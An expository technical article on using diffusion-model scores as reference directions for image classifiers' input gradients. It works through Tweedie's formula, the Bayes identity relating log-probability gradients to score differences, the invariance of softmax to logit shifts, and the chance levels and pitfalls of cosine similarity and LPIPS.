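# Diffusion-model scores as reference directions for classifier input gradients

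## Classifier gradients, diffusion scores and the idea of comparing them

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The *input gradient* is the derivative of one of the classifier's outputs with respect to every pixel value. It has the same shape as the image, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has an input gradient of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the output changes as that pixel value increases.

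A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. To do this, it estimates another image-shaped vector, the *score*, which gives the change in pixels that most quickly makes an image more probable. Since 2023, researchers have used the score as a reference for the input gradient to find out whether a classifier has learned directions that belong to the images themselves. They also ask whether robust classifiers, which keep their answer when the input changes slightly, have done so more than ordinary ones.

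### What input gradients look like

When an image changes slightly, the classifier's output changes by approximately the inner product of that change with the input gradient. The gradient is therefore a linear summary of the classifier around one image, which makes it an obvious candidate for explaining the classifier's decisions. Yet Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) observed in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that few people looked at the raw gradient, because for image classifiers it is noisy and hard to interpret. Researchers smoothed it first. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that the smoothing hid a real defect, since attackers use the same raw gradients to build adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

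Several methods make a classifier more robust. In adversarial training, an inner loop searches for the small perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's loss, and the network then learns from the perturbed image. Gradient-norm regularization penalizes the squared length of the input gradient, usually the gradient of the loss. Training with noise adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with its average output over many noisy copies of the input, which makes it possible to prove that the prediction stays constant within a certain distance of the input.

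Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradient penalty made gradients easier to read. A year later, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the better-known observation that adversarial training has a similar effect. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they plotted the gradient of the loss for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so its gradient is the log-probability gradient with the sign reversed. The plots showed no coherent pattern for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible features, after only clipping and rescaling for display. Tsipras and colleagues also moved test images a long way in the direction of rising loss. The images took on features of another class when the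 network was adversarially trained, but became noisy versions of the originals when it was not.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to one class, then changed its pixels step by step to lower the classifier's loss for that class. The results resembled real members of the class, although the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. With small changes, the same procedure filled in missing regions and sharpened low-resolution images.

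The name *perceptually aligned gradients* is associated with a third paper, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), in which Kaur, Cohen and Lipton asked whether the effect was specific to adversarial training. They took an ImageNet network smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, averaged the gradient of the target class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, and used that average for gradient ascent on the image. Recognisable objects appeared here too, though often without overall coherence. One synthetic solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. More smoothing noise tended to give a single object, and less gave scattered fragments. Kaur and colleagues took these results as support for the conjecture that aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. Two methods are limited evidence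 for a general claim, although adversarial training and smoothing are quite different from each other.

### The score and the data manifold

The score of a probability density p(x) is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x). It points in the direction in which the log-density grows fastest. Taking the logarithm is useful because the constant that makes the density integrate to one, which nobody can compute for images, drops out of the gradient. Song and Ermon (2019) based a method for generating images on the score in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*.

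For clean images, however, the score may not exist. Almost every random setting of the pixels looks like television static, and natural images seem to occupy a very thin part of the space of all settings. The manifold hypothesis, as stated in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022), is that the data lie on an unknown surface, the *data manifold*, whose dimension is smaller than the number of pixels. For handwritten digits, one can picture this surface as ten separate pieces, one per digit. At each image, some directions run along the manifold, such as making a pen stroke slightly thicker, and the rest leave it, such as adding static. A "direction that belongs to the data" is one that runs along the manifold.

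A surface of lower dimension has no volume in pixel space, so data on it have no ordinary density there and the gradient of the log-density is undefined. Song and Ermon showed the practical effect on CIFAR-10. When they trained a network to estimate the score of the clean images, the loss first fell and then fluctuated irregularly. The loss converged after they added almost invisible Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

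The remedy is to define the score for noisy images. If we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel of a random image, the result has a density p(x; σ). This *noised density* is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image. *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (2025) points out that this density is positive everywhere in pixel space, even though the clean images have zero volume. Its score therefore exists at every point, but depends on the noise level σ.

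Averaging only over the images of one class c gives p(x | c; σ), and the gradient of its logarithm is the *conditional score* of that class. The corresponding gradient for all images together is the unconditional score. In the diffusion literature, "conditional" can also mean something else. In Fu and Wang (2026), *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, for example, it refers to a density given one particular clean image, which appears below under a different description.

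### How a denoiser yields a score

Diffusion models rarely output a score directly. Many of them contain a *denoiser*, a network D(x, σ) that receives a noisy image x and the noise level and predicts the clean image. The conversion takes one line:

∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

The numerator is the denoiser's correction to the image, and dividing by σ² puts it on the scale of a log-density gradient. *Manifold Induced Biases* credits the result to Miyasawa (1961); statisticians usually call it Tweedie's formula. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) derives it for a finite set of images as follows.

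1. The noised density at x is the average height, at x, of the Gaussian bumps around the clean images.
2. The gradient of the bump around a clean image y equals the height of the bump times (y − x)/σ².
3. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the function itself. The score is therefore a weighted average of the vectors (y − x)/σ², in which each clean image has a weight proportional to the height of its bump at x. That weight is the probability that y was the image underneath the noise.
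4. The denoiser with the smallest expected squared error outputs the average of the clean images with the same weights. Subtracting x and dividing by σ² gives the score.

A one-pixel image can illustrate the calculation. The pixel's value ranges from −1 (black) to +1 (white), and only two clean images exist, one black and one white, equally common. The noise level is σ = 0.5 and the noisy pixel has the value x = 0.4. At x, the height of the bump centered on a clean image with value y is proportional to exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)), which is exp(−0.72) = 0.487 for white and exp(−3.92) = 0.020 for black. White therefore has a weight of 0.961 and black a weight of 0.039. The best denoiser outputs 0.961 × 1 + 0.039 × (−1) = 0.922, and the score is (0.922 − 0.4)/0.25, or about 2.09. The score is positive, so a slightly lighter pixel is more probable. As a check, moving the pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 raises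 the log-density by about 0.021, which matches the score times the step of 0.01.

If white and black are also the two classes, the conditional scores are even simpler, because each class contains only one image. The score is (1 − 0.4)/0.25 = 2.4 for white and (−1 − 0.4)/0.25 = −5.6 for black.

The score depends strongly on the noise level. At σ = 2, the same pixel value of 0.4 is weak evidence for white, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The best denoiser outputs 0.10, so the score is (0.10 − 0.4)/4 = −0.075. It has changed sign and now points towards the middle of the dataset. Karras and colleagues show the same tendency on CIFAR-10, where the ideal denoiser's output approaches the average of all training images as the noise grows.

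Nobody can compute the sum in step 3 for real images, because the set of possible clean images is unknown, so training has to replace it. Each noisy training image is made by adding noise to a known clean image. The vector (y − x)/σ² is therefore also known for that pair, and a network can learn to predict it. This method is called *denoising score matching*. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2011 paper by Pascal Vincent.

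This works even though the target for a single pair is usually not the score. In the one-pixel example, the score at x = 0.4 is 2.09, but the target is 2.4 when the clean image was white and −5.6 when it was black. The network receives only x, so it must give the same output in both cases. The output that minimises the expected squared error is the average of the targets, 0.961 × 2.4 − 0.039 × 5.6 ≈ 2.09. Fu and Wang show in general that the expected squared error is the squared distance between the network's output and the true score, plus the scatter of the individual targets around that score. The network does not affect the scatter, so minimising the error on the known targets also minimises the error on the unknown score.

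Predicting the clean image y instead of (y − x)/σ² changes the error only by a factor that depends on σ, so an ordinary denoiser trained on squared error can be used to estimate the score. If the denoiser also receives the class label during training, it estimates the conditional score for the same reason. This holds exactly for the best possible denoiser, which a trained network only approximates.

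### Why compare the two

The findings on robust classifiers rest largely on people looking at pictures, which is weak evidence. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, say that purely qualitative descriptions of perceptually aligned gradients had held back attempts to explain them. They also recall that, in earlier research on explanations, judging methods by visual quality had favoured some that produce striking maps whatever the model does.

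Automatic measures of image quality are also inconclusive. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' generated images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233, higher is better) but much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, lower is better). Their explanation is that the Inception Score is higher for images that another classifier labels with confidence, and images made by following a classifier's gradient are likely to be labelled that way.

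A more basic reason to distrust visual inspection is that a gradient can look like noise and still follow real regularities in the data. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, while many other features each correlate only weakly with it. With 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1, shifting each mean by 0.03 according to the label lets a classifier that simply averages them get more than 99% of cases right. That classifier's gradient is spread evenly over the 10,000 features, and a person would see no pattern in it. An adversary who moves every feature by 0.06 makes the classifier wrong in almost every case. Even the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which outputs the true class probabilities, is not robust on this dataset.

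The input gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier would be the natural standard of comparison, but nobody has that classifier for real photographs. Srinivas and colleagues say they would ideally compare with the gradient of its class probability. They use the conditional score from a diffusion model as a proxy because, they argue, both vectors lie along the same data manifold, but they concede that the proxy is only approximate. Bayes' rule gives a closer link between classifier gradients and scores, but it also involves the unconditional score.

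A diffusion model is a useful reference because it is independent of the classifier being tested. It has its own network and training task, and its training doesn't involve the classifier, so agreement between the two cannot come from one having been trained to imitate the other. They are less independent if they were trained on the same images, since both can then reflect that dataset's peculiarities. Srinivas and colleagues believed they were the first to quantitatively compare robust classifiers' input gradients with independent estimates of the score.

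Any such comparison requires three choices. The first is which vectors to compare. The classifier's gradient may be that of a logit, a log-probability or a difference of logits, and the reference may be a conditional score, an unconditional score or the difference between them. The second is the noise level of the reference. Srinivas and colleagues used σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The third is the measure of similarity. They used LPIPS, which passes both vectors as images through AlexNet, an older image network, and compares the activations inside it. Its designers meant it to match human judgements of similarity, so it stays close to the original question of what looks meaningful. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, instead measures how closely their directions agree in pixel space.

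## Which classifier gradient corresponds to which score

Bayes' rule relates classifier gradients to scores exactly, but the relation depends on which output one differentiates. If a classifier outputs the true class probabilities, the gradient of a class's log-probability equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, and the gradient of the log-odds between two classes equals the difference between their conditional scores. Researchers who want to explain a classifier most often differentiate a single logit, but its gradient equals a score only under an additional assumption that ordinary training does not enforce.

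### The Bayes identity

Let p(c | x; σ) be the probability that a noisy image x belongs to class c, when the noise level is σ. Bayes' rule expresses it through the noised densities:

p(c | x; σ) = p(x | c; σ) p(c) / p(x; σ)

Here p(c) is the share of all images that belong to class c. It does not depend on the pixels, so it drops out when we take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to x:

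∇ log p(c | x; σ) = ∇ log p(x | c; σ) − ∇ log p(x; σ)

The left side is the input gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier's log-probability. The right side is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, which we call the *score difference*. In the one-pixel example, at x = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the conditional score of the white class was 2.4 and the unconditional score was 2.09, so the log-probability of white should rise by 0.31 per unit of x. Moving the pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 does raise it by about 0.003.

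Designers of image generators rely on the same identity. To steer a diffusion model towards a class, they first added the gradient of a separate classifier's log-probability to the score, a method called classifier guidance. Classifier-free guidance later put the score difference in place of that gradient, as Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) explain in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, and so removed the need for the classifier. Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024), in *No Training, No Problem*, derive the identity in one line. If we write both scores in terms of denoisers, with D(x, σ, c) for the one that receives the class label, the noisy image itself cancels:

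score difference = (D(x, σ, c) − D(x, σ)) / σ²

The score difference is therefore the change in the denoiser's predicted clean image when it receives the label, divided by σ². Both sides of the identity refer to the same noise level. A classifier of clean photographs does not output p(c | x; σ), so even a perfect score difference is only an approximate reference for its input gradient.

### Confident predictions and log-odds

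The unconditional density is the sum of the class densities, each multiplied by the share of its class. Differentiating its logarithm gives an average of the conditional scores, with the class probabilities at x as weights. If sᵢ stands for the conditional score of class i, and we leave out σ for brevity, the identity becomes

∇ log p(i | x) = sᵢ − Σⱼ p(j | x) sⱼ

The weights add up to one, so anything all the conditional scores share cancels. Srinivas and colleagues use this form in a proof about what they call the distractor, a part of the image that is statistically independent of the class. If the task were to tell cats from dogs, the background would be a distractor if both animals appeared equally often in front of every kind of background. The conditional score of the cat class contains directions that make the background more probable. The dog class's score contains the same directions,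 so the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient is zero on the background.

Separating the term for class i from the rest of the sum shows how confidence enters:

∇ log p(i | x) = (1 − p(i | x)) × (sᵢ − average score of the other classes)

The average weights the other classes by their relative probabilities. As the classifier becomes certain of class i, the factor 1 − p(i | x) goes to zero and shrinks the whole gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of a classifier's log-probability to correct half-finished images inside a generator. Because this gradient shrinks, the correction stops by itself once an image reaches the right class.

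The shrinking makes it harder to compare directions reliably. Although multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that random effects of training can easily dominate a gradient that is close to zero. The reference has a similar weakness when the gradient is small, because the score difference is then much smaller than the two scores being subtracted, each of which has its own estimation error.

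The *log-odds* of two classes, log p(i | x) − log p(j | x), avoid the factor. Both log-probabilities contain the same unconditional score, which cancels:

∇ log [p(i | x) / p(j | x)] = sᵢ − sⱼ

In the one-pixel example, the log-odds gradient of white against black is 2.4 + 5.6 = 8, and it is 8 at every pixel value. The log-probability gradient of white is 0.31 at x = 0.4 but only 0.013 at x = 0.8, where white has a probability of 99.8%. The log-odds are easy to obtain from a network because they equal the difference between two logits. With more than two classes, however, the user has to choose the second class, and the gradient describes only that pair.

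### Logits as log-densities

Neither form of the identity assigns a meaning to a single logit. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed one. Write f_c(x) for the logit of class c. They define a joint density of image and class as

p_θ(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where θ marks a density implied by the network and Z is an unknown constant that makes the total equal one. Summing over the classes gives the implied density of the image alone, p_θ(x) = Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) / Z. Its logarithm is, up to a constant, the *log-sum-exp* of the logits, log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)). Dividing the joint density by p_θ(x) gives back the ordinary softmax, so the reinterpretation leaves the classifier's predictions as they were.

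Z does not depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradients. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is then the network's implied unconditional score. The gradient of a logit is the implied score of the joint density of image and class. It is also the implied conditional score, because the joint density is the conditional density times the class's prior probability, which does not depend on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret assume equally common classes here, but the gradient is the same without that assumption. In this literature, an *energy* is the negative of an unnormalised log-density, so the joint energy is the negative logit and the marginal energy is the negative log-sum-exp.

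The log-probability that a softmax classifier outputs is the logit minus the log-sum-exp, so its gradient is a difference of two terms, as in the Bayes identity. The identity guarantees only that the differences agree, not that the logit gradient equals the conditional score or that the log-sum-exp gradient equals the unconditional score. In the one-pixel example, the conditional score is 2.4 and the unconditional score is 2.09, a difference of 0.31. A classifier with a logit of 8x for white and 0 for black outputs the same probabilities, but its logit gradient is 8 and its log-sum-exp gradient is 7.69, again a difference of 0.31.

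To produce this match, Grathwohl and colleagues trained the log-sum-exp as a density model alongside the usual classification loss. Training raised the log-sum-exp on real images and lowered it on images sampled from the network itself. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. Its generated images had an Inception Score of 8.76, close to the 8.91 of Song and Ermon's score-based model, but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance (38.4 against 25.3).

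Without such training, the implied density can be badly wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-100 images and measured how an ordinary network's logits changed. On average, the implied density was higher for the noisy images than for the real ones.

### The shift that softmax cancels

Srinivas and Fleuret also give the general reason why a logit gradient need not match any score. Adding any function g(x) of the image x to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The class probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient therefore stay the same at every image, but every logit gradient changes by ∇g(x).

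Subtracting the class-c logit f_c from every logit makes the logit of class c and its gradient zero everywhere, without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

Training on class probabilities cannot determine the logits uniquely, because the loss depends on them only through the softmax. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows this for a network trained to reproduce another network's probabilities. The best logits equal the logarithms of the target probabilities plus a constant shared by all classes, so the difference between two logits equals the log-odds of those two classes. The constant may vary with the image x, so it is a function g(x).

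Adding the same function of x to every logit leaves p(c | x) unchanged but changes p_θ(x). Grathwohl and colleagues knew this and used that freedom to define the density. The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a logit gradient reveals when the network was not trained as a density model. On that question, the objection seems methodologically decisive, because the classifier's predictions do not determine its logit gradients.

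Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients often look structured if they could be anything. They hypothesize that a network's implied class densities come to resemble the real ones during training. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with different terms added to the loss. One term, score matching, pulls the logit gradients towards the conditional score, another pushes them away from it, and a third penalizes their length. They then generated images by gradient ascent on a logit and had a separate classifier identify the intended class.

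| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Pulled towards the score | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Pushed away from the score | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Srinivas and Fleuret pushed one network away from the score and pulled another towards it. The first was more accurate, but its logits were far worse for generating images, so accuracy is evidently a poor guide to the implied density. However, the experiment does not isolate the shift, because the additions changed the networks' predictions as well as g. The gradient penalty succeeded even though it contains no density objective. This surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, and they did not explain it.

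Papers differ in which gradient they use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) differentiates log-probabilities and notes that logits are the more common choice. When Srinivas and colleagues compared robust classifiers with diffusion scores, they used logit gradients, in one version summed over all classes. Their similarity values therefore depend on g as well as on the classifiers' predictions.

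### Whether robust training restricts the shift

One argument for trusting the input gradients of robust classifiers is that adversarial training uses them. The inner-loop attack follows the input gradient at each step, so the gradient influences what the network learns next. Bojan and colleagues add adversarial training to their correcting classifier to keep its gradients stable and meaningful.

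The argument works for log-probabilities but not directly for logits, because adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the logit gradients without changing the class probabilities. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which is the same for every g. The shift also doesn't affect the usual penalty on the loss gradient, or the penalty in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, on the divergence between the class probabilities of a clean image and its perturbed copy.

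A penalty on the logit gradient, however, does depend on g. Suppose the penalty is on the squared length of the correct class's logit gradient, and the class probabilities are exact. Averaged over the possible labels of an image, the penalty is smallest when the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients is zero. Setting g = −log-sum-exp achieves this and turns the logits into log-probabilities. Such a penalty would therefore favour logit gradients that match the score difference rather than the conditional score.

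Adversarial training may still restrict g indirectly, because a network computes all its logits from the same internal features. If those features respond little to an attack, the shared part of the logits probably stays steady too. Energy-based studies of robust classifiers provide some evidence for this. Adding g to the logits lowers both energies by g, so a network whose energy barely changes under small perturbations cannot have a large, rapidly varying g.

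*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2021) found that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real images, and attributes robust classifiers' ability to generate images to this. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia et al., 2024) compared the marginal energy of each image with that of its adversarial copy. The gap was smaller in more robust classifiers, and all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking, had a smooth marginal energy, although adversarial training does not explicitly enforce this.

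On CIFAR-10, *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean energy difference between clean and adversarial images of 10.18 for a standard network, 1.46 for an adversarially trained one, and 5.93 for the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues. Training the logits as a density therefore reduced the difference much less than adversarial training did. A later paper by Mirza's group, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), adds a loss term that keeps this difference small during training. Unlike the standard robust losses, this term depends on g.

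Mirza and colleagues also show that an ordinary network's implied density can be higher for adversarial images than for real photographs. The classification loss equals the joint energy minus the marginal energy, so an attack that raises the loss tends to raise the joint energy and lower the marginal energy, and lower marginal energy means higher implied density. Against a non-robust CIFAR-10 network, the standard attack produced images with much lower marginal energy than real photographs.

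A smooth energy can still be incorrect. If the log-sum-exp were flat around an image, its gradient would be zero and the logit gradient would equal the log-probability gradient, so the right reference would be the score difference. The conditional score is the right reference only if the gradient of the log-sum-exp equals the true unconditional score, and none of these energy measurements tests that. They make an arbitrary shift in a robust classifier less likely, but they don't show which score its logit gradient should match.

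### A worked example with two Gaussian classes

An example with two classes of two-pixel images shows how much the choice matters. The classes are equally common, and within each class the pixel values are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The means are (2, 0) for class 1 and (−2, 0) for class 2, so only the first pixel carries information about the class. These distributions already include the added noise.

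The score of a Gaussian with unit covariance is its mean minus x. At x = (1, 1.5), the conditional scores are (1, −1.5) for class 1 and (−3, −1.5) for class 2. The log-odds are 4 times the first pixel value, here 4, so class 1 has a probability of 0.982. Weighting the conditional scores by 0.982 and 0.018 gives an unconditional score of about (0.93, −1.5). Subtracting this from the class 1 score gives a score difference of about (0.07, 0). The second component is exactly zero because both classes have the same mean for the second pixel.

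Classifiers A and B both output the true class probabilities at every x. A's logits are the log-densities of the classes. B's logits are 2x₁ and −2x₁, where x₁ is the first pixel value. Apart from a constant, B's logits equal A's plus the shift g(x) = ½‖x‖², whose gradient is x.

| Output differentiated at x = (1, 1.5) | Classifier A | Classifier B | Candidate reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | (1, −1.5) | (2, 0) | Conditional score: (1, −1.5) |
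| Log-sum-exp | (0.93, −1.5) | (1.93, 0) | Unconditional score: (0.93, −1.5) |
| Log-probability of class 1 | (0.07, 0) | (0.07, 0) | Score difference: (0.07, 0) |
| Log-odds, class 1 against class 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | Difference of conditional scores: (4, 0) |

The cosine between the logit gradient and the conditional score is 1 for classifier A and 0.55 for classifier B, even though the two classifiers make identical predictions. The log-probability and log-odds gradients match their references for both classifiers. At x = (3, 1.5), both classifiers are almost certain of class 1, and the log-probability gradient shrinks to about (0.00002, 0), while the log-odds gradient remains (4, 0).

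The contrast is larger with 3,072 pixel values, as in a CIFAR-10 image. Let the class means again be 2 and −2 in the first value and 0 in all the others. The Bayes-optimal classifier is still right 97.7% of the time, and its log-probability gradient still has only one non-zero component. The conditional score of a typical image from class 1 has 3,072 components of similar size and a length of about √3,072 ≈ 55. The cosine between the gradient and this score is the score's first component divided by its length. Its sign varies from image to image, and for 95% of images it lies between −0.035 and 0.035. The cosine between the gradient and the score difference is exactly 1 for every image.

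Spreading the same distance between the class means evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, instead of concentrating it in one, rotates the whole setup and leaves every cosine unchanged. These numbers do not predict what a real classifier would get, because real photographs are not Gaussian and their classes may differ in many more directions. They do show that a cosine near zero with the conditional score does not prove that a classifier has learned the wrong directions.

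The exact match also requires a very accurate diffusion model. For an image whose first value is 1, each of the two scores has a length of about 55, while their difference has a length of 0.07. A 1% error in either score would be nearly eight times as large as the difference.

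## What cosine similarity measures between two image-sized vectors

The examples above compared vectors by their *cosine similarity*, which is the inner product of two vectors u and v divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If v is the gradient of a function, a short step along u changes the function by about cos(u, v) times as much as a step of the same length along v, the direction of steepest increase.

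Multiplying either vector by a positive number does not change the cosine, which is useful here because the length of a log-probability gradient depends on the classifier's confidence and the length of a score depends on the noise level. Length does matter when a gradient steers an image generator, because a gradient with the right direction can still be too large. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) therefore measures the gradient's error by the mean squared difference from the true gradient.

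The cosine keeps the sign, so using the gradient of the loss instead of the log-probability turns 0.3 into −0.3. Some studies discard the sign. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) subtracts every angle above 90° from 180°, and *How Much To Guide* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2025) takes the absolute value of the inner product. A comparison with a reference direction needs the sign because, when the reference is a score, a negative cosine means a small step along the classifier's gradient makes the image less probable.

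### The chance level for random directions

Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If we choose the axes so that u lies along the first one and scale v to length one, their cosine is the first component of v. The squares of v's d components add up to one and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and 0.009 for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels (d = 12,288).

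Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). For large d, this is close to a narrow Gaussian around 90°, so large cosines are rare. Among 100,000 random pairs of vectors with 3,072 components, BenShmuel found that the smallest angle was 85.29°, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.08.

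By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations above chance on CIFAR-10 and 11 on the larger images, but it is still weak agreement. The component of u along v accounts for a fraction cos² of u's squared length, so at a cosine of 0.1, 1% of the squared length lies along the reference and 99% is perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.5, 75% is still perpendicular. Averaging over thousands of test images estimates the mean cosine more precisely but does not make the agreement stronger.

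A high cosine can also mislead, because two vectors with a cosine close to one can still differ greatly along a few dimensions, as *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) cautions. At a cosine of 0.99, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other has 14% of that vector's length. If that part fell entirely on one of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, it would be almost eight times the size of the vector's typical component.

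### Why images raise the chance level

The formula 1/√d applies when every direction is equally likely, but vectors derived from images usually have similar values at neighbouring pixels. Suppose two unrelated random vectors of CIFAR-10 size are constant within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and equal in all three colours. Each has only 64 independent values, so the standard deviation of their cosine is 1/√64 = 0.125, and a cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance.

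For less regular cases, one can replace d by an effective number of dimensions, the *participation ratio*:

N = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the average squared length of the vectors along their i-th principal direction. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives an equivalent form, the square of the average squared length divided by the average squared inner product of two independent vectors. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√N, provided the lengths do not vary much. In an extreme example from Sahu and colleagues, the inputs are random vectors with 50 components, but the true gradient and the faulty one are both zero in every component except the first. Their cosine is therefore 1 or −1 wherever neither gradient is zero, although 1/√50 is only 0.14.

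The chance level is simpler to measure than to calculate. One baseline compares the classifier's gradient with the score of a different image, which shows how much agreement comes from general smoothness and layout. Another compares it with the score of the same image for a different class, which also accounts for image content unrelated to the class.

The baseline with a different class is probably much harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues compared the conditional and unconditional scores of four public text-to-image models, averaging over 20 prompts, and found a fairly high cosine throughout almost all of generation. Their inputs were noisy images, so part of the similarity presumably comes from the noise that both scores remove. *TCFG* (2025) decomposes both scores into singular vectors and finds close matches only among the most important ones, which suggests that most of the agreement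 comes from a few directions.

Two classifiers can also have a high cosine before either has learned to tell the classes apart. BenShmuel trained two networks from different random weights to distinguish CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations of the same test images. The average angle was near 90° before training and below 40° (a cosine above 0.77) after one training step, when both networks were still at 50% accuracy. BenShmuel traced the effect to the first weight updates, which were correlated even when the two networks learned from different images. A barely trained classifier is therefore a useful third baseline.

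### Pixel scales, resizing and dominant frequencies

The cosine depends on the units of the pixel values. For example, a two-pixel gradient (1, 1) and a reference (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we measure the first pixel in units twice as large, the first component of both vectors doubles, giving (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

Classifiers often rescale pixels by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. Both vectors should therefore be taken with respect to the same pixel values, either before or after rescaling. The choice makes little difference if the channels' standard deviations are nearly equal. Switching from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 1 multiplies every component by the same factor and leaves the cosine unchanged, but it doubles the numerical value of σ.

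Resizing can have a much larger effect. Suppose the gradient and the reference share a smooth component that is constant within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and each adds independent pixel noise with nine times that component's variance. Their cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels divides the noise variance by four and raises the cosine to 0.31, and using blocks of 4 by 4 raises it to 0.64, although the classifier has not changed. The chance level also rises, because the averaged vectors have fewer components. When the classifier needs a larger image than the diffusion model, the cleanest solution is to treat the enlargement as part of the classifier and differentiate through it, which gives a gradient with respect to the small image.

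A single pattern shared by both vectors can also account for the whole cosine. If brightening all pixels equally makes up a tenth of each vector's squared length and the remaining parts are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.1. Natural images vary mostly at low spatial frequencies, so broad patterns like this one may account for much of a measured cosine. A Fourier transform preserves inner products, so researchers can use it to report the cosine separately for each frequency band.

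### Cosine similarity and LPIPS

LPIPS, the measure that Srinivas and colleagues used, is a learned distance between two pictures, based on AlexNet's activations. Two vectors are close under LPIPS if they show similar edges and textures in roughly the same places. A high cosine similarity instead requires the vectors to agree pixel by pixel. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel gives a cosine of −1 with the original, although a viewer would hardly notice the change.

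Cosine similarity and LPIPS also treat a reversed vector differently. Replacing v by −v always changes the cosine from c to −c. As a picture, −v is the photographic negative of v, with the same outlines but opposite contrast. AlexNet's response to a negative follows no simple rule, so the LPIPS distance may rise a lot or hardly at all. A low LPIPS distance therefore does not establish that a step along the classifier's gradient makes the image more probable. LPIPS also requires converting the vectors to pictures, and its value can depend on how one scales their positive and negative components to fit the pixel range.

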